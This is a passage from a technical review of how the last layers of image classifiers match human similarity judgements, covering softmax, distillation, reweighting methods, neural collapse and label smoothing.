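In this example, softmax keeps the order of the pairs but makes a wolf and a husky look almost as different as a wolf and a truck. How much this lowers a score depends on the measure. Suppose a second husky photograph has the same features as the first, and people rate the two huskies 10 for similarity, a wolf and a husky 7, and a truck and any animal 0. The penultimate features, the logits and the probabilities all have a perfect rank correlation with these ratings. But the features and the logits each explain 97% of the variance in the ratings, while the probabilities explain only 47%.

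Softmax can also change the order of the similarities. Suppose a blurred photograph gives all three classes a logit of 1. The wolf's logits are more similar to the husky's (0.83) than to the blurred photograph's (0.47), but its probabilities are much more similar to the blurred photograph's (0.59) than to the husky's (0.04). This happens because the blurred photograph's probability is spread over every class, so it overlaps somewhat with that of any other image.

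Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues found a similar distortion in a real network in *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (2020). They ran a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places on 36,500 photographs, and measured how strongly the scores for each pair of classes rose and fell together. With probabilities, the similarities were so skewed that they could hide the broad structure and show only small clusters. With logits, the classes fell into two large groups, indoor and outdoor scenes. Ranking the scores also removed the skew, but gave a rougher picture than the logits. The similarities are between classes rather than photographs, but they come from the same table of scores.

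Peterson and colleagues measured the share of variance explained, so this problem can affect their score for the softmax layer. They also standardised the features and fitted a weight to each one, which can enlarge the values of a class whose probabilities are always tiny, but this stretches or shifts all of a class's values together. If one picture has a probability of 0.98 for a class and two others have 0.02 and 0.00001, the last two will still be almost indistinguishable.

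You can still recover the logits from sufficiently precise softmax probabilities, apart from a number shared by all classes, because the logarithm of each probability is the logit minus that number. Softmax mostly changes how much weight each difference between logits gets.

### Similarity in the wrong answers

Engineers knew about this problem before psychologists began comparing layers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to imitate a large one, a method they called distillation. They argued that much of what the large network has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. It is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The network may give one handwritten 2 a one in a million probability of being a 3 and a one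 in a billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

Numbers this small have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided all the logits by a constant *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / (exp(*z*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*z*₁₀₀₀/*T*)).

At *T* = 1 this is the usual softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In the toy example, a temperature of 4 raises the wolf-husky cosine from 0.04 to 0.65 and the wolf-truck cosine to 0.11, which restores much of the grading. At very high temperatures, imitating the probabilities becomes equivalent to imitating the logits after subtracting each picture's average logit.

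Their experiments with handwritten digits support the claim that wrong answers carry similarity information. A small network trained in the normal way made 146 errors on the test set. When it also learned to match a large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74, close to the large network's 67. They also tried removing every 3 from the distillation examples. After they corrected the constant for the class "3", the distilled network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned what a 3 looks like from how much other digits resembled one.

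Ordinary training hardly constrains very negative logits, so Hinton and colleagues warn that they could be very noisy. For a very small network, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which suggests that ignoring these logits can help. The cosine between raw logits gives them full weight. In the toy example, the shared −4 for "truck" raises the similarity between the wolf and the husky. A moderate temperature might therefore match human similarity judgements better than either the usual probabilities or the raw logits, and this would be easy to test.

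### The number of dimensions

Peterson and colleagues linked the weaker match with human judgements at AlexNet's output to the reduction from 4,096 features to 1,000. If the reduction caused the fall, GoogLeNet's match should barely fall at this step, because it only goes from 1,024 features to 1,000. Their published layer-by-layer analysis covers only AlexNet, so it cannot test this prediction.

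A more basic objection is that a layer with 1,000 outputs can represent every similarity among the photographs in each set. Each set contains 120 photographs, and 120 points always fit into 120 dimensions with all their inner products intact.

Human judgements seem to need even fewer dimensions. Models fitted directly to people's odd-one-out choices come close to the noise ceiling with 45 dimensions per object in the model that Muttenthaler and colleagues used, and 66 in the one that Mehta and Bonner used for the larger THINGS release. The size of the output layer is therefore a poor explanation for its weaker match with human judgements. The match depends much more on which directions the class weights keep, how strongly they stretch them, and whether softmax is applied afterwards.

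### Dog breeds and everyday categories

The directions that the class weights keep depend on ImageNet's list of classes, which has 120 breeds of dog but no class for "dog". The inner product of two pictures' logits adds up one product per class, so 120 of its 1,000 terms concern dog breeds. If two pictures both look somewhat like dogs, many of those terms can raise their similarity, whereas a kind of object with a single class contributes only one term. Peterson and colleagues' animal photographs include no dogs, yet 120 of the network's outputs still measure how much each animal resembles a particular breed of dog.

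Softmax creates the opposite problem. If a network is confident about the breeds, its output probabilities for an image of a Dalmatian and an image of a poodle barely overlap, although most people would call both dogs.

Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category, the level at which people first recognise and name things. Children often hear both "dog" and "Dalmatian" for the same animal, whereas a standard classifier learns only the narrow label. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this difference matters by replacing the 1,000 ImageNet labels with 308 basic-level ones and training an InceptionV3 network on them from scratch. The paper then compared raw inner products in the last hidden layer with human ratings for 120 photographs. The standard network explained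 38% of the variance in the ratings, and the one trained on basic-level labels explained 57%. The basic-level network also separated natural from artificial things, a distinction that was not in its labels.

Retraining only the standard network's last block of layers, with basic-level labels included, again gave a result of 57%. This suggests that much of the mismatch arises late in the network. But the standard InceptionV3 may be an unusually weak starting point, since the paper notes that an earlier network trained on the narrow labels explained about as much variance as the improved one.

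Mehta and Bonner's newer experiments strengthen the case. Like their AlexNet-style networks, ResNet-50 and two more recent designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, matched human similarity judgements at least as well with a few broad classes as with 1,000 narrow ones. AlexNet-style networks trained with broad labels on only 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the training set, matched those judgements better than a 1,000-class network trained on all of it.

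Both groups compared hidden layers with people, so their results show that narrow labels affect the features *h* as well as the class weights *W*. Broad labels lead the network to arrange the pictures differently, so discarding detail alone does not give the same benefit. Mehta and Bonner reduced the features of networks trained on broad and narrow labels to their main directions of variation and compared them with brain recordings. The two kinds of network still scored differently when few directions remained, whereas they should have scored alike if broad training only removed fine distinctions.

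## Reweighting the features to fit human judgements

Reweighting uses human judgements to decide how much each of a network's features should count. It leaves the network itself unchanged, whereas broader labels change the features. Reweighting usually makes a layer match human judgements better. It can also change which of the last two layers matches them better, so the comparison between those layers depends on how the weights are fitted.

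### One weight per feature

Peterson and colleagues started from an older idea in psychology, that the similarity of two things is a weighted sum of the features they share. It is hard to estimate both the features and the weights from people's judgements, so they took the features from a network and estimated only the weights.

Suppose a table *F* has one row of features per picture. The raw similarities of all pairs are the inner products of its rows, *FF*ᵀ. The weighted model is

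*S* = *FDF*ᵀ,

where *D* is a diagonal matrix, a table with one weight per feature on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For two pictures *i* and *j*, the predicted similarity is

*s*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ᵢₖ *f*ⱼₖ.

To predict the human rating for a pair of pictures, the method multiplies the two pictures' values for each feature, multiplies each product by that feature's weight, and adds up the results. Since the features are fixed, finding the weights is an ordinary linear regression. Each pair of pictures is a data point, its human rating is the outcome, and the 4,096 products of feature values are the predictors.

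In the toy example, the wolf (4, 2, 0) and the husky (4, 0, 0) have the products 16, 0 and 0. If people rate this pair 8, a weight of 0.5 for unit 1 predicts the rating exactly. But the weights of units 2 and 3 can't be estimated from the ratings, because neither unit is active in more than one picture.

A regression with thousands of weights can easily fit accidents in the data. Peterson and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. They chose λ by six-fold cross-validation: fit the weights to five sixths of the pairs, predict the rest, and repeat until every pair has had its turn. The results below are for the penultimate layer of VGG, the best of their networks, as percentages of the variance in the ratings:

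| Picture set | Raw | Fitted, tested on new pairs | Fitted, tested on new pictures | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58 | 84 | 74 | 90 |
| Automobiles | 51 | 79 | 58 | 83 |
| Fruits | 27 | 53 | 36 | 57 |
| Furniture | 19 | 67 | 35 | 65 |
| Various | 37 | 72 | 54 | 70 |
| Vegetables | 27 | 52 | 35 | 62 |

On average, fitting raises the variance explained from 37% to 68%, the near doubling that Peterson and colleagues emphasise. When they held out whole pictures, the average was only 49%, so more than half of the improvement depends on the fitting data including other pairs with the same pictures. Each picture belongs to 119 pairs, and about 99 of them remain in the fitting data when a sixth of the pairs is held out.

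Peterson and colleagues also checked for overfitting by scrambling the predictors. The regression then always explained less than 1% of the variance, which shows that the original regression wasn't fitting pure noise. But scrambling also breaks the link between pairs that share a picture, so the check can't measure how much the regression gains from familiar pictures. The column for new pictures is a better guide to how reweighting would perform on photographs that nobody has rated.

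### Weights from one kind of object fail on another

The weights also depend heavily on the kind of object. Peterson and colleagues fitted weights to each of the six sets and tested them on the other five. In all 30 combinations, these weights predicted the ratings worse than the raw features did. Weights fitted to animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture. Even weights fitted to fruits explained only 14% for vegetables, about half of what the raw features explained.

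Peterson and colleagues expected this, since each set covers only a small range of pictures and so gives information about only a few of the features. They also compare the weights to attention. Someone comparing fruits probably attends to what distinguishes them and ignores what separates fruits from trucks, while the network has to tell all 1,000 classes apart. If so, no single set of weights would be right for every comparison.

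Fitting one set of weights to all six image sets together worked much better, doubling the variance explained from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to five sets explain between 53% and 63% of the variance in the sixth, but these figures look doubtful. The figure for fruits is 63%, above the reliability of the ratings (57%) and far above what weights fitted to other fruit pictures achieved (36%). Animals, the easiest set in every other test, has the lowest figure. One would expect this pattern if each figure described the five sets used for fitting, because leaving out animals would lower their average.

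### A full matrix fitted to odd-one-out choices

A model with one weight per feature cannot represent cases where two features mean much the same to people, or where one counts against another. Muttenthaler and colleagues removed this limit with a linear probe, a square matrix *M* that turns the feature vector *h* into a new vector *Mh* of the same length. *M* has 4,096 × 4,096 entries (about 16.8 million) for VGG16's penultimate layer and one million for the logits.

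They fitted the matrix to odd-one-out choices, which requires a rule for turning similarities into choices. If *S*ₐᵦ is the inner product of the new vectors for pictures *a* and *b*, the model's probability that people choose *a* and *b* as the most similar pair among *a*, *b* and *c* is

exp(*S*ₐᵦ) / (exp(*S*ₐᵦ) + exp(*S*ₐ꜀) + exp(*S*ᵦ꜀)).

With the toy similarities of 16, 0 and 0, the predicted probability that people will pick the truck as the odd one out is almost 100%. If *M* shrinks every feature to a quarter of its size, the similarities become 1, 0 and 0, and the probability drops to 58%. The matrix therefore controls how confident the predictions are as well as which features count. It is fitted to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of its squared entries.

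The test used only objects that were absent from the fitting data, so it corresponds to the stricter column in the table above. The gains also carried over to the two experiments in which other people arranged other pictures on a screen. Peterson and colleagues' weights, by contrast, did not carry over from fruits to vegetables. The most likely reason is the range of the THINGS data, which cover 1,854 kinds of object, with most triplets comparing very different things.

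Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried a less direct method, using dimensions that people can interpret. An earlier model, fitted only to human choices, describes each THINGS object with 45 numbers for properties such as being an animal or having to do with sport. They used ridge regression to predict each number from a network's features, then used the predictions to answer odd-one-out questions. For most networks, the penultimate features explained over 70% of the variance in the most important dimensions, and less in the minor ones. Across networks, the odd-one-out accuracy correlated at 0.98 with that of the linear probe. It was slightly higher than the probe's, probably because the 45 numbers came from choices about all the objects, including those in the test.

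### Why fitting favours the penultimate layer

After a full fit, the penultimate layer nearly always matches people better than the logits. This is expected because multiplying the penultimate features by *AW*, where *W* contains the class weights, reproduces any fit *A* to the logits. The reverse is not true, because no matrix applied to the logits can recover information that *W* has discarded.

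This argument holds even though the probe is square, because the similarities depend on *M* only through *M*ᵀ*M*. A square matrix can always produce the required *M*ᵀ*M*, even in networks with fewer penultimate features than classes.

The same reasoning applies to linear classifiers, which helps explain why penultimate features usually gave higher accuracy than logits on the 12 other image collections that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested. Several of these collections require fine distinctions between species of birds, models of cars or types of aircraft, and the information missing from the logits is probably useful for making them.

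With a full matrix and unlimited data, the penultimate layer will always fit human judgements at least as well as the output layer. Its better fit in Muttenthaler and colleagues' reweighted comparison is therefore weak evidence that it organises pictures as people do. The result mainly shows that 433,000 triplets were enough to make use of the layer's extra information.

With only one weight per feature, the penultimate layer can fit human judgements better or worse than the output layer, because it cannot reproduce the way the class weights mix features. Both of the 2017 AlexNet profiles used one weight per feature.

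A strong penalty can also remove the guarantee. In the toy network, the identity matrix reproduces the raw similarities of the logits, and its squared entries sum to 3. The penultimate features need a matrix whose squared entries sum to 20 to produce the same similarities. Penalizing large entries may therefore lead to a worse fit in the penultimate layer. Researchers usually choose λ separately for each layer, which compensates for a difference in the overall size of the activations, but not for class weights that stretch some directions more than others.

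The last condition is having enough pictures. If a layer's feature vectors for *n* pictures are linearly independent, a full matrix can reproduce any table of similarities that inner products can form. With 84 pictures, both the 4,096 penultimate features and the 1,000 logits of VGG16 can normally do this. The two layers then fit the known pictures equally well, and how well they predict similarities for new ones depends largely on the penalty.

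### VGG16 and the 92 objects

In Jozwik and colleagues' study, fitting did not help VGG16's two hidden fully connected layers, perhaps partly because there were too few pictures (each fit used 84 of the 92). That cannot be the whole explanation, because fitting with the same pictures and participants did improve AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers, which also have 4,096 units each.

Jozwik and colleagues suspected that sparse features could explain the difference, if VGG16's features were sparser than AlexNet's. Their model adds up squared differences between features. If a unit responds to only five of the 84 pictures, it adds distance to the 395 pairs of one of these pictures and one of the other 79. Only ten pairs show how the unit's activity varies among pictures that activate it. Its weight will therefore mostly reflect how far those five pictures happen to lie from the rest,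 which helps little with a new picture. If a unit responds to none of the 84 pictures, the regression can't estimate its weight.

Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues, in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, provide independent evidence that the number of pictures matters. They repeated Peterson and colleagues' ridge regression on the penultimate layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, fitting on 96 pictures from each set and testing on 24 new ones. Fitting improved the predictions for animals, furniture and the mixed set, but made them worse for fruits and vegetables and very slightly worse for automobiles. Peterson and colleagues' own test with new pictures showed gains in all six sets, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the procedure. With about a hundred pictures, a failure like VGG16's is not surprising, and it is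 only weak evidence about whether the layer contains the right information.

### Fewer dimensions or fewer features

If thousands of weights are too many for a hundred pictures, one remedy is to compress the features into fewer numbers. In *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023) used a matrix to reduce VGG-19's 4,096 penultimate features to a short list of weighted sums for each picture. The inner product of two pictures' lists predicts the human rating of their similarity. They tried lists of 1 to 64 numbers on Peterson and colleagues' six image sets.

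Predictions stopped improving much after 10 to 20 numbers, and six were enough to explain 60% of the variance in the animal ratings. With two numbers, the animals split into primates and everything else, and with six they also formed groups such as birds, rodents and wild cats.

This may reflect the network as much as people. Jha and colleagues ran the same procedure on similarities computed from VGG-19 itself, with up to 1,920 pictures per set, and again needed only 10 to 20 numbers. Within one kind of object, many of the network's features seem to be redundant.

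The short lists did not predict the ratings better than one weight per feature. Even with 64 numbers, they scored below Peterson and colleagues' results for new pictures in all six sets, though only by a point or two for automobiles and furniture. A list of 64 mixtures still requires 262,144 fitted weights, so the model is very flexible despite the short list. Jha and colleagues also fitted one model to all six sets together. It predicted animals, automobiles and the mixed set well, but fruits, vegetables and furniture needed more specific features. Peterson and colleagues' doubtful figures for the left-out sets show nearly the reverse order.

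Tarigopula and colleagues restricted the model more severely, by keeping or deleting each feature without changing its strength. Their method, called pruning, has three steps:

1. Remove each feature in turn and measure how much the match with the human ratings falls.
2. Rank the features by this loss.
3. Starting from an empty set, add the features back in order of rank, and keep the set that gives the best match.

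The method kept between 557 and 830 of the 4,096 features on average, depending on the set of pictures. Tests on new pictures gave the following percentages of variance explained:

| Picture set | All features, no fitting | Ridge weights | Pruning | Pruning, then ridge weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 61 | 71 | 75 | 72 |
| Automobiles | 51 | 50 | 55 | 49 |
| Fruits | 33 | 25 | 39 | 31 |
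| Furniture | 29 | 34 | 38 | 35 |
| Various | 43 | 50 | 56 | 51 |
| Vegetables | 32 | 27 | 41 | 30 |

Tarigopula and colleagues conclude that the network already gives the relevant features about the right strength, and that irrelevant features merely dilute them. They point out that reweighting the pruned features made the predictions worse in every set. But pruning is essentially reweighting with every weight set to 0 or 1, so a regression could in principle find the same solution or a better one. It did not do so with 96 pictures, which shows that restricted models overfit less, but graded weights might still predict human judgements better with several thousand pictures.

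They also object that reweighting ruins the network as a classifier. When they multiplied VGG-19's penultimate activations by the ridge weights, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.7% to about 9%, while pruned networks scored between 56% and 66%. Much of this drop probably comes from negative weights, which turn evidence for a class into evidence against it. When the regression allowed only positive weights, accuracy was only slightly lower than after pruning.

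In a second study, Tarigopula and colleagues pruned both the penultimate layer and the logits to match activity patterns in eight regions of the human brain. For new pictures, the average correlation with brain activity rose from 0.08 to 0.13 for the penultimate layer and from 0.09 to 0.16 for the logits. These correlations are weak, and brain activity is not the same as judged similarity. Still, the result is consistent with the argument that the penultimate layer doesn't necessarily match better than the logits when the fit is restricted.

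### Different features for different categories

Pruning also helps explain why weights transfer so poorly from one kind of object to another. In *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) pruned VGG-19 separately for each of Peterson and colleagues' image sets and compared the features that remained. They measured overlap as twice the number of shared features divided by the combined size of the two feature sets, so 0 means no shared features and 1 means identical sets. Among the image sets other than the mixed one, overlap was 0.28 for fruits and vegetables and 0.13 to 0.20 for all other pairs.

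Bavaresco and colleagues regard even the lower values as above chance, which they put at 0.04 to 0.1. That estimate seems too low, because random sets of the same sizes, drawn from 4,096 features, would overlap by 0.14 to 0.20 on average on this measure. Only the pairing of fruits and vegetables clearly exceeds that. For the other pairs, knowing whether a feature survived for one category barely helps predict whether it survived for the other. This supports their main conclusion, that different categories rely on different features, more strongly than they claim.

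However, the categories share more information than their lists of features suggest, because different features can carry the same information. Bavaresco and colleagues described 50,000 ImageNet pictures with the features that survived pruning for each category, and found the main direction along which the pictures varied. The pictures' positions along this direction correlated at 0.90 between fruits and vegetables, and at 0.69 between animals and fruits, whose features overlap little more than random sets would. Furniture and transportation were more distinct. The researchers also pruned on all the available ratings without holding any out, so some of the differences between the lists will be due to chance.

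### A good fit can identify the wrong network

The better a flexible fit predicts human judgements, the less we may learn from it about the original layer. The fit shows which information is present in the layer, but the network itself may give that information very little weight.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this problem with simulations in which they knew the right answer. They took 20 vision networks and fitted a full matrix for each to 4.5 million THINGS choices. They then adjusted the randomness of each network's choices to match the disagreement among people. They used one network at a time to generate new choices in place of the human participants. They fitted all 20 networks, including the one that generated the choices, to these choices from scratch and tested which best predicted further choices about new pictures. If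 fitted accuracy identifies the right representation, the network that generated the choices should predict best.

With a few thousand choices, the true network fit best less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 it did so less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. Reducing every network to 500 features, so that all the matrices had the same size, did not help. In a larger group of 30 networks, the success rate levelled off near 70%. With 4.2 million choices, the best-fitting network had the same type of training as the true network (supervised, self-supervised or on images with text) in only 74% of the simulations.

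Avitan and Golan found that fitting the networks to human judgements moves them all toward the same human-like arrangement of objects, which removes much of what distinguishes them. The networks whose arrangement had to change most were the hardest to identify from their own choices.

These simulations compare networks, and for classifiers they use only the penultimate layer, but the problem probably affects comparisons between layers too. Avitan and Golan describe earlier work in which Kornblith and colleagues tried to match corresponding layers in copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Flexible measures failed to identify the right layer, while one without fitted weights succeeded. Avitan and Golan caution that the flexible measures were not tested on new data, so overfitting could explain their failure. Comparing the last two layers of a classifier is also difficult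 because the penultimate layer can be reweighted to reproduce the logits. If people's similarity judgements worked exactly like a network's logits, a full fit with enough data would give both layers the same score.

There are good reasons to fit anyway, as Avitan and Golan accept. Even a network that processed pictures much as people do would be unlikely to give every feature the same weight people give it, and people also differ from one another. Fitting also raises accuracy on the human THINGS choices, which averaged 43.2% across the 20 networks for raw features, 49.4% with one weight per feature and 55.5% with a full matrix. The simulations count even a narrow loss as a failure, so they don't show that large differences between fitted models are meaningless. Muttenthaler and colleagues' matrices also improved predictions for other people doing a different task, which they could hardly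 have done by fitting quirks of the THINGS data.

A less flexible fit may be a good compromise. In the same comparison, a matrix that produced only 30 mixtures reached 55.7% and did better than the full matrix for 16 of the 20 networks. Avitan and Golan found that identification generally improves as flexibility falls, but predictions get worse.

They also suggest choosing pictures for which the models' predictions differ, since models often all select the same odd one out from a random triplet. To compare the last two layers of a classifier, researchers could show people triplets for which the penultimate features and the logits give different odd ones out. Each human answer would then match one layer's choice or neither, and the comparison would not require fitting any weights.

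## How the training objective shapes the last layers

A classifier's features depend on its training objective, or loss, as well as its labels. The loss is a formula that computes a penalty from the class scores and the correct label. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to lower the average penalty, so networks with the same design, pictures and labels can arrange those pictures differently if their objectives differ. Some objectives preserve much more of the similarity between classes than others do.

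### What cross-entropy rewards

For a picture of class *c*, the softmax cross-entropy loss is

*L* = −*z*_c + log(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₁₀₀₀)),

which equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The first term rewards a high score for the correct class, and the second penalises high scores in general. Together they push the penultimate features *h* in the direction

*w*_c − (*p*₁*w*₁ + … + *p*₁₀₀₀*w*₁₀₀₀),

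where *w*ₖ is the row of class weights for class *k*. The features move towards the weights of the correct class and away from those of every other class, in proportion to its current probability.

The toy network assigns the wolf photograph probabilities of 98.2% for "wolf", 1.8% for "husky" and 0.0006% for "truck". The push on the photograph's features is about 0.018 × (−1, 4, 0), where the vector is the difference between the wolf and husky weights. This push raises unit 2, the only unit that distinguishes the wolf from the husky. If repeated steps moved the wolf's features from (4, 2, 0) to (3.9, 2.4, 0), the wolf-husky cosine would fall from 0.89 to 0.85. The truck class has almost no influence because its probability is already so low.

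Cross-entropy pushes hardest to separate the classes that the network still confuses, which are often classes that people find alike. It also pulls all photographs of wolves towards the same class weights, which reduces the differences among those photographs.

These effects are concentrated near the output. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different objectives. They compared the layers of 18 of these networks using centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA that compares two networks' tables of picture similarities. Most layers were very similar whatever the objective, and consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th of the network's 16 blocks. The objective also made little difference when the researchers retrained the whole network on each of eight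 new tasks, with average accuracy ranging only from 85.1% to 86.4% across objectives.

### Neural collapse

If training continues long enough, the pull within classes and the push between them can lead to a very regular arrangement, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks on seven image collections, including ImageNet, and continued into what they call the terminal phase, when the networks already classified nearly every training picture correctly. The loss can still fall during this phase because the probability of the correct class can always move closer to 100%.

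To describe the arrangement, take the average penultimate features of all training pictures in a class, and subtract the average over all classes. The result is the centred class mean. Papyan and colleagues found that four things happen as training goes on:

1. The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so all its pictures get nearly the same features.
2. The centred class means approach equal lengths, and every pair of them approaches the same angle.
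3. The weights of each class line up with its centred mean, apart from an overall scale.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The shared angle follows from simple algebra. Suppose there are *C* centred means, each of length 1, and every pair has the cosine *x*. Centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum must be zero as well:

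*C* + *C*(*C* − 1)*x* = 0, which gives *x* = −1/(*C* − 1).

With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −0.5, and the means form an equilateral triangle. With four, the cosine is −0.33, and the means form a regular tetrahedron. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so any two means are almost at right angles. No other arrangement with equal angles puts the classes further apart.

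### What complete collapse would do to similarity

In a fully collapsed network, a training photograph of a wolf would be as far from one of a husky as from one of a truck. In a triplet test using training photographs from three different classes, every triplet would be a three-way tie, whether similarity was measured by distance or centred cosine. Guessing would match people's answers a third of the time.

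The logits would be no better, because the class weights line up with the class means. A wolf photograph would get one high score, for its own class, and 999 equal lower ones. Papyan and colleagues point out that such a classifier does not tend to confuse any pair of classes more than another. After complete collapse, the final layer would also apply the same stretch to every direction that separates the class means, so it could not bring out the contrast between animals and everything else, as it may in a network that has not collapsed.

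Reweighting would help only with classes in the fitting data. Since the class means point in independent directions, a full matrix could move wolves next to huskies and away from trucks. But it could not predict that foxes, if left out of the fitting data, belong there too, because the features would not contain that similarity.

All this applies to pictures from the training set. Collapse does not determine where the network puts a new photograph, including one of an object outside its classes, such as many of those in THINGS. The features of such a photograph can still lie between several class means.

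### How far ImageNet networks go

Papyan and colleagues' ImageNet networks moved steadily towards this arrangement, but their training was unusual. They used 600 pictures per class, less than half of the standard set, and no data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and similar changes that stop a network from memorising pictures). These choices make it easier to fit the training set almost perfectly, but they also produce poor classifiers. VGG19 reached a final test accuracy of 50.1% and ResNet152 reached 64.5%, compared with 72.4% and 79.3% for the versions in Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison. The networks that psychologists compare with people have therefore probably collapsed less.

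An ImageNet network trained in a more usual way supports this. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) plotted the penultimate features of Inception-v4, which has an accuracy of 80.9%, for images of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. The two kinds of poodle lay close together and far from the tench, and were hard to separate even in the training images. A fully collapsed network would have put the three classes at equal distances from each other.

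Collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before the terminal phase and strengthen gradually. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the equal spacing of class means as approximate, and lists network size, loss and optimisation among the conditions that researchers have linked to it.

Collapse on the training pictures may not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows this for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The paper also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training pictures went with worse performance on test pictures or new tasks. Papyan and colleagues, by contrast, present collapse as beneficial. In their results, most networks improved slightly during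 the terminal phase, but two of the three ImageNet networks got worse, with DenseNet201's accuracy falling from 65.0% to 62.4%.

Neural collapse is therefore best treated as a tendency of the last layers during training. It is a reason to expect similarity between classes to weaken there, but it isn't enough to predict how much agreement with people a given network will lose.

### Label smoothing

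A common adjustment to the objective pushes networks more directly towards equal spacing. Ordinary training uses hard targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing takes a small share α of the target and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes:

new target = (1 − α) × old target + α/*K*.

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, label smoothing sets the target to 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each wrong one. Engineers use it because it discourages overconfidence and often improves accuracy a little.

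With hard targets, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead, and the wrong logits can differ greatly from one another. Under smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by the same amount, which is log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, for the numbers above. At that minimum, "husky" and "truck" have the same logit for an image of a wolf.

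In the toy network, with three classes and α = 0.1, the target for each wrong class is 0.033. The wolf photograph's probabilities for "husky" (0.018) and "truck" (0.000006) are both too low, so training would raise both scores. It would push the truck's score up more than twice as strongly, because its probability is further from the target. This would continue until the two scores were equal.

Müller and colleagues explain label smoothing's effect on the penultimate layer by treating each class's weights as a template. If all templates have about the same length, a class's logit is higher when the features lie closer to its template. Label smoothing therefore encourages features that are close to the correct class's template and equally far from all the others.

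"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" plots the features of two versions of Inception-v4, one trained with hard targets and one with label smoothing. With hard targets, the features of each class formed a broad cluster, and there was a gradual transition between the poodles and the tench, so one could measure "how much a poodle is a particular tench". Label smoothing made the clusters much tighter and virtually erased this information. The two versions had the same accuracy, so the change could not be detected from classification performance.

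"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" uses distillation experiments to show that label smoothing removes information from the logits too. A small network can learn from the wrong-class scores of a large one only if those scores reflect similarity. On handwritten digits, a large network trained with hard targets and dropout, which switches off random units during training, made 0.67% errors, and a small network that learned from it made 0.74%. A large network trained with label smoothing made fewer errors, 0.59%, but the small network that learned from it made 0.91%.

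Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training picture the network was given. They used 300 pictures from each of two classes. This information rose quickly at the start of training and then slowly declined, especially with label smoothing. Late in training, the difference revealed only slightly more than the picture's class.

Later work distinguishes two effects of label smoothing, which reduces variation within a class, such as differences between one poodle and another, and moves similar classes apart. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) presents this separation as an advantage because it makes similar classes easier to distinguish. The separation probably harms the match with human judgements more than the reduced variation does, because most THINGS triplets compare objects of different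 kinds, and the answer depends on which kinds lie close together.

*Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports a direct, small-scale check using networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of ten kinds of clothing. Label smoothing placed all the class centres at about the same distance from one another, while hard targets preserved differences in distance between pairs of classes. The paper's own variant of label smoothing produced tight clusters and kept those differences, so tight clusters don't have to be equally spaced.

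### Six objectives on the same network

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Kornblith and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks on the THINGS triplets, which shows whether these changes affect agreement with human judgements. The table covers six of the objectives. The last column comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the penultimate features to recognise car models.

| Objective | Change from ordinary softmax cross-entropy | ImageNet accuracy | Raw odd-one-out accuracy | Accuracy on car models |
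|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 76.94% | 50.89% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | Spreads part of the target over all classes | 77.63% | 45.78% | 54.8% |
| Logit penalty | Penalises the squared logits | 77.67% | 47.67% | 48.3% |
| Logit normalisation | Scales the logits to a fixed length | 77.83% | 51.05% | 45.4% |
| Dropout | Switches off random penultimate features in training | 77.42% | 51.26% | 54.7% |
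| Cosine softmax | Scores classes by the cosine of features and class weights | 77.86% | 52.82% | 36.7% |

Label smoothing lowered raw agreement by 5.1 points, about 15% of the distance between guessing and the noise ceiling. Another ResNet-50, trained with ordinary softmax for an earlier study, scored 51.02%. Differences of a few tenths therefore probably mean little, but five points is large. Classification accuracy cannot explain the drop, because the label-smoothed network was slightly more accurate.

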